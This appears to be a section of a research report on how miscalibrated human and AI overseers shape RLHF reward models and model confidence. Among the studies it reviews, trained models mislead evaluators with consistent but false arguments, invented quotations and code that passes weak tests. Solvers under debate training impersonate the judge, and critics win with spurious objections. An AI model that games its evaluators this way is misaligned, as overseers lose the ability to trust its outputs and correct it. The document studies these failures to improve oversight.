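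In this experiment, Google's Gemini model stood in for human annotators, taking on a randomly chosen persona for each label. The autoraters may therefore have learned how Gemini's answers vary, which could differ from human disagreement as much as the model-made digit labels did. They would also learn any errors the personas share. If every persona favours longer responses, an autorater that predicts their votes perfectly will favour longer responses too.

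### Is the strength of a preference informative?

Khorasani and colleagues tested whether strong preferences are more reliable in HelpSteer3, a dataset with the same grades as HelpSteer2. They set aside one annotator's verdict on each comparison and looked at cases where the others all agreed on the better response. When the others' preferences were weak (an average strength of 1 to 1.5 out of 3), the remaining annotator agreed with them 96.35% of the time. When their preferences were stronger, the remaining annotator agreed 100% of the time.

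This result may come from how the dataset was prepared. For HelpSteer2, Wang and colleagues kept three similar ratings per comparison and dropped the comparison if those ratings were more than two points apart. If HelpSteer3 went through the same filter, two annotators who preferred A could appear with a third who preferred B only if both had rated A "slightly better". On the scale of −3 to 3, a rating of "better" for A is at least three points from any rating that favors B. The filter would therefore produce 100% agreement at the higher strengths whether or not strong preferences are more reliable.

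Khorasani and colleagues say that the test does not establish that strength is calibrated as confidence. It also can't show whether a strong grade means that one response is much better or that the comparison was easy to judge. Telling these apart generally requires several suitable comparisons for the same prompt, and all but one of the 6,765 prompts in their HelpSteer2 training data had only one pair of responses. Their training method, which combines strength with an estimate of each prompt's uncertainty and a correction for length, beat ordinary DPO in 65% to 68% of comparisons on HelpSteer3. Because the method changes all three at once, this result doesn't show how much the strength labels contributed.

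There is therefore little direct evidence on confidence in preference labels. The studies of reward models used grades of preference strength, agreement between annotators or labels from an AI, and the studies that collected people's uncertainty trained image classifiers. None of them collected overseers' estimates of how likely their preference verdicts were to be right, checked those estimates against an independent standard and then trained a reward model on them. The formulas show how each kind of error would change the rewards, but not how common or large those errors are in the data that laboratories use.

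## What happens when a model is trained on the approval of miscalibrated overseers?

A reward model learns overseers' mistakes and reproduces them in its scores, and the next stage of training pushes the main model towards outputs that score well. The overseers then judge outputs unlike those used to measure their calibration.

### How a calibration figure goes out of date

The process has four steps:

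1. Overseers approve answers that look right, including some that are wrong.
2. The reward model learns to give high scores to whatever those answers have in common.
3. Training makes the main model produce more of it.
4. Overseers judge the new answers, whose remaining errors are harder to see.

This can spoil calibration even if overseers treat each kind of answer as before. In a hypothetical example, they approve 70% of right answers, 10% of wrong answers with a visible mistake, and 90% of wrong answers with a convincing argument. Training again multiplies the probability of each kind of answer by e^(r/β), where the reward r is the approval rate and β is 0.25 here.

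| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 50% | 66% |
| Visibly wrong answers | 40% | 5% |
| Convincing wrong answers | 10% | 29% |
| Answers that overseers approve | 48% | 73% |
| Share of approved answers that are right | 73% | 63% |
| False acceptance rate | 26% | 79% |

The model's accuracy has risen by 16 points, but its approval rate has risen by 25. An overseer who had learned to be 73% confident in approved answers is now overconfident by 10 points. New labels from the same overseers would not correct this, because the overseers would approve the convincing errors again.

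Training on approval makes approval a less reliable sign of correctness only if overseers approve convincing errors more often than right answers. If they approved them no more often, training would make approval more reliable by removing the errors that overseers can spot. Experiments therefore need to test whether models learn errors that people prefer to correct answers.

### A test with people

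Wen and colleagues ran the main direct test in 2024. They trained two small models, each with 7 billion parameters and far weaker than current systems. One answered two-option questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs for APPS, a set of difficult coding problems.

The question-answering model was trained with one of two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on human verdicts from Khan and colleagues' debate study, and the general one on comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models. For programs, the reward depended only on whether the code passed the two easiest tests for the problem.

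Thirty-five experienced readers evaluated the answers. They had three minutes per answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience evaluated the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. Neither group knew whether an output came from the model before or after training.

| | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
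|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| QuALITY, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases while correctness barely changed. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators didn't try less hard, either. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests.

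An error rate of 58.5% is worse than guessing between two options. If about half the answers were right, the figures for the task-specific reward imply that evaluators approved about 55% of right answers and 41% of wrong ones before training, and about 48% of right answers and 65% of wrong ones afterwards. An approved answer would then have been right 57% of the time before training and 42% after. This estimate is rough because the false acceptance rates cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, but it suggests that evaluators found the trained model's wrong answers more appealing than its right ones.

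Evaluators also became more confident in their mistakes. On QuALITY, they approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. On programming, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence, perhaps because the students knew that hard programs usually have bugs. They held back even though the payment rule favoured claiming certainty. Because of that rule, the ratings show the direction of the change but not how overconfident the evaluators were.

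A rating of 50%, or "unsure", counted as a rejection, so some of the rise in false acceptance may come from people who would previously have been unsure and now leaned towards approval.

Training changed the outputs in ways that defeated the evaluators' methods. Before training, the question-answering model sometimes defended one option and then drifted to the other, which exposed its errors. Afterwards its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more believable. The trained model's programs had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the student evaluators relied more on tests, but passing those tests had become much weaker evidence that a program worked. In one case the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, though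 such programs typically failed the evaluator's first test.

### Was the training realistic?

The time limits can't by themselves explain the increase, because evaluators had the same limits before and after the model was trained. They may explain the size of the increase, since three minutes is not enough to read a story of about 5,000 tokens, but Wen and colleagues did not test people with more time.

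The researchers based the programming reward on two simple tests after a pilot study in which people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program. Although this reward also looks crude, its correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one evaluator and another and higher than the 0.49 between verdicts and true correctness. However, the reward did not include any actual human judgements.

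When models were trained on the true reward, which they earned only for right answers or programs that passed every test, correctness improved, and approval and false acceptance rose far less than under the flawed reward or not at all. This comparison used 160 of the original 250 questions. It suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reward training in general, caused the larger increases. On programming, evaluators also became better calibrated. On QuALITY, the true reward did not depend on how well the model explained its answers, and the model's weak arguments left many evaluators unsure. Because "unsure" counted as a rejection, the low false acceptance there partly reflects doubt about correct and incorrect answers alike.

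Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025) examined the code and raised a more serious objection in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. During training, the reward models on QuALITY saw the question, the options and the argument, but not the story. The model being trained saw only the opening of the story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases. Neither could do much to favour correct answers, so persuasion was almost the only way for the model to earn a higher reward.

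Chandna and colleagues reproduced the original pattern with the general reward, in which the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the full story, switched to the newer Llama 3.1 8B, and had it reason before answering. As the reward rose, accuracy now rose too, from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model failed to improve, but the change of model or instructions must also account for some of the difference.

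The original study's first author said that the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiments hadn't seen the story either. But those judges could rely on verified quotations and often an opposing debater. One could still defend the design as a simulation of hurried overseers who never open the source. But even with such overseers, most developers would let the model read the text it is answering questions about.

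The critique does not invalidate the human measurements. People who had the story did approve more wrong answers after training. But the critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF produces this effect, or one of this size. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, retrain the programming model or test the task-specific reward, so nobody has rechecked the rise from 41.0% to 65.1%. The reward model used in that result had the same blind spot. The programming training set-up cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, which is a less serious flaw but could also have encouraged strange code.

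### Why confident language wins approval

A model can gain approval by sounding sure, without inventing evidence. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave language models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or authoritatively. One group of annotators rated the quality of the responses from 1 to 5, and another marked whether each response contained particular kinds of error. The researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

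Annotators missed many factual errors and many misrepresentations of the source text. They missed more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They reported more factual errors in cautious responses than in ordinary ones, although the researchers found fewer in the cautious responses. Cautious responses tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be false.

Quality ratings rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68. This correlation alone doesn't show that an assertive tone raised the ratings, since good responses may deserve such a tone. Factual errors lowered the ratings much less than refusals to answer did. A reward model trained on such ratings would probably learn to favour assertiveness and to penalise falsehood only lightly.

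There is only preliminary evidence that training on the approval of miscalibrated overseers makes models more assertive. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, was more assertive than the other models they tested at the same level of rated quality. But they compared different models, not one model before and after training. They also did not ask annotators how confident they were, so their study measured missed errors but not calibration.

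### Reward models that prefer high stated confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested reward models for the same preference. They took pairs of responses from RewardBench and added a random confidence score between 0 and 10 to each response. When two copies of the same response differed only in that score, the reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher score, whether the response was good or bad. Attaching high scores to worse responses and low scores to better ones made the reward models choose the worse response much more often.

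Models trained with such rewards also reported higher confidence. On common-sense questions, they mostly gave scores near the top of the scale, while their earlier versions used a wider range. Ordinary reward training generally raised accuracy but worsened both the ECE and the AUC.

The reward models probably did not learn this preference for high scores directly from overseers, because preference datasets seldom contain numerical confidence scores. The models may have generalized from a preference for assertive wording, or they may have treated a confidence score of 9 out of 10 as a good mark for the response. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations.

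Leng and colleagues propose two corrections to PPO, or proximal policy optimization, a standard algorithm for training a model on rewards. PPO-M changes the reward model. It adds a high confidence score h and a low one l to both responses in a pair, where c is the response that annotators chose and j the one they rejected, and minimizes

$$-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(c,h)-R(c,l)\bigr)-\ln\sigma\bigl(R(j,l)-R(j,h)\bigr)$$

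The reward model then learns to favour high confidence in chosen responses and low confidence in rejected ones. PPO-C leaves the reward model alone and adjusts its scores during training:

$$r = \hat r + 2\,(\hat r-\Delta)(s-0.5)$$

Here r̂ is the score for the response without its stated confidence, Δ is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. A response that scores one point below average loses 0.8 at 90% confidence and gains 0.8 at 10%.

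Both methods lowered the ECE and raised the AUC relative to ordinary PPO, with similar or better accuracy. For Llama3-8B on school mathematics problems, PPO-M cut the ECE by 6.44 percentage points. Neither method needs anyone to supply correct answers.

However, both methods treat approval as a sign that confidence is deserved, so if overseers preferred a persuasive falsehood, the model would get more reward by stating it with high confidence. PPO-C also isn't a proper scoring rule. Like the payment of r or 1 − r dollars discussed earlier, it gives the highest expected reward for claiming 100% whenever the model's expected score is even slightly above average.

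An independent comparison was less favourable. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) reports ECEs on trivia questions of 0.326 for PPO-M and 0.361 for PPO-C, compared with 0.346 for a model simply asked for its confidence. The AUC for PPO-M was 0.53, close to chance. The models also differed in accuracy, so other differences between them may have affected the result.

More recently, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, traced much of the inflated stated confidence in two 3-billion-parameter models to a small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers. They compared how each model processed its own wrong answer with how it processed the right answer in the same place. The components responsible were largely the same across three sets of questions. Adjusting them reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.492 to 0.111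 in one model and from 0.570 to about 0.02 in the other.

The lower ECE could come from lowering every confidence score, which would not help identify errors, as with Judge B in the first example. Zhao and colleagues also studied only finished models, without comparing them before and after reward training, so their results show where the overconfidence arises but not whether approval created it.

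### How the cue misleads the next overseer

Steyvers and colleagues found that readers become more confident in an answer when the model sounds sure. That is reasonable as long as the model sounds surer when it is right. Suppose a model is right half the time, and expresses certainty in 80% of its right answers and 40% of its wrong ones. An answer that sounds certain then has a 67% chance of being right. If training raises the two rates to 98% and 95% without changing the model's accuracy, that chance falls to 51%. Overseers who still assume it is 67% will be overconfident by 16 percentage points.

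The overseers' labels then strengthen the pattern. Assertive wording widens the reward gap, as length does, and this increases the pressure on the next model to sound certain.

### Scoring the model's own confidence

A laboratory could break this link by rewarding the model for accurate confidence. Bani-Harouni and colleagues did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The model answered a trivia question and then stated its confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Its reward was its score under the logarithmic scoring rule, with a cap at both ends of the scale. The researchers kept the answer fixed while training the confidence, so the model could not improve its score by choosing answers that were easier to be sure about.

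They report substantially better calibration, which carried over to kinds of question the model had not been trained on. Its answers were graded automatically against known answers, so no overseer was involved.

If overseers supplied the verdicts, the rule would no longer reward the truth. The model would do best to state its chance of approval. Let p be the probability that its answer is right, H the share of right answers that overseers approve, and F the false acceptance rate. The best report is then

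$$pH + (1-p)F$$

With H at 80% and F at 65%, a model would report 65% confidence in an answer it was certain was wrong and 80% in one it was certain was right. Its stated confidence would reflect the overseers' errors and pass them back to the overseers. To avoid this, the laboratory needs expert verdicts on at least a random sample of answers, as it does when it pays people by such a rule.

### Debate as a source of reward

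Debate might stop the loop earlier by helping the judge reject persuasive errors before training rewards them. All the training experiments below used AI judges.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used competition mathematics to train a model roughly as capable as Gemini 2.5 Flash. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed during training. In the simpler set-up, the judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate set-up, a second copy of the model argued that the solution was wrong before the judge voted, and this critic's reward was one minus the solver's.

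Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to insert text that impersonated the judge, and by the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions contained such text. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the judge kept its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones much longer, and accuracy stayed near its peak.

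Peak accuracy was 72.6% without the critic and 74.7% with it, compared with 77.3% for training on known answers. The steadier accuracy is more useful than the two extra points, because a laboratory with no known answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't stop training at the right moment.

Debate also rewarded the critic for misleading the judge. In early experiments without a word limit, the critic won almost every debate by writing at length. Limits of up to 150 words stopped this but also kept the critic from fully explaining subtle errors. Kenton and colleagues expect debaters to end up exploiting the judge during training unless developers restrict them. Critics told to confirm correct solutions learned to attack them anyway, because the reward outweighed the instruction.

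The solver learned to exploit the judge faster when the judge compared two solutions, as in preference labeling, instead of assessing one, because the judge's preference depended on things other than correctness.

Kenton and colleagues describe parallel experiments by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections and reward hacking got worse. Wells and colleagues used easier mathematics problems, most of which the starting model could already solve before they restricted its reasoning. The two studies conflict less than they seem to, since Kenton and colleagues' critic also exploited the judge before they limited the length of its responses.

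*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that small amounts of noise in the judge's feedback can cause a disproportionate loss of accuracy when a model learns through debate. It also finds that having the debaters compete can work less well than having them cooperate.

Replacing the judge with a stronger one does not necessarily help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), models trained on the approval of judges that reason before deciding learned to produce misleading outputs that scored well with a separate, more trusted judge and on a widely used benchmark. A second judge is a poor safeguard if it shares the first one's weaknesses, and the same would be true of a second group of overseers.

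Debate could also improve the labels themselves. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal tested this in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), using five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. In the baseline, open consultancy, the stronger model in each pair advised and the weaker one judged. Adding a critic clearly improved the weaker judge's labels in three of the five pairs, mainly by lowering false acceptance by 7 to 10 percentage points. One opening criticism helped as much as a full debate.

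In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge tended to summarize the criticism instead of checking it. In one example from their companion article, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, the critic correctly warned that a program failed when its input was zero. The judge rejected the objection with high confidence, citing a special case that the code did not contain.

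Elasky and colleagues did not train any models on these labels, and they caution that better labels may not produce a better or more robust model. Training would push the solver toward whatever errors the critic still missed.

People may respond differently from AI judges. Carro and colleagues gave both the same kind of debates. Debate helped the human judges, as described earlier, and raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the drop narrowly missed statistical significance. A person would presumably notice a solution written as if it came from the judge. But people are also swayed by the kind of long, assertive arguments that the critics learned to use. These studies did not train a model on debates judged by people.
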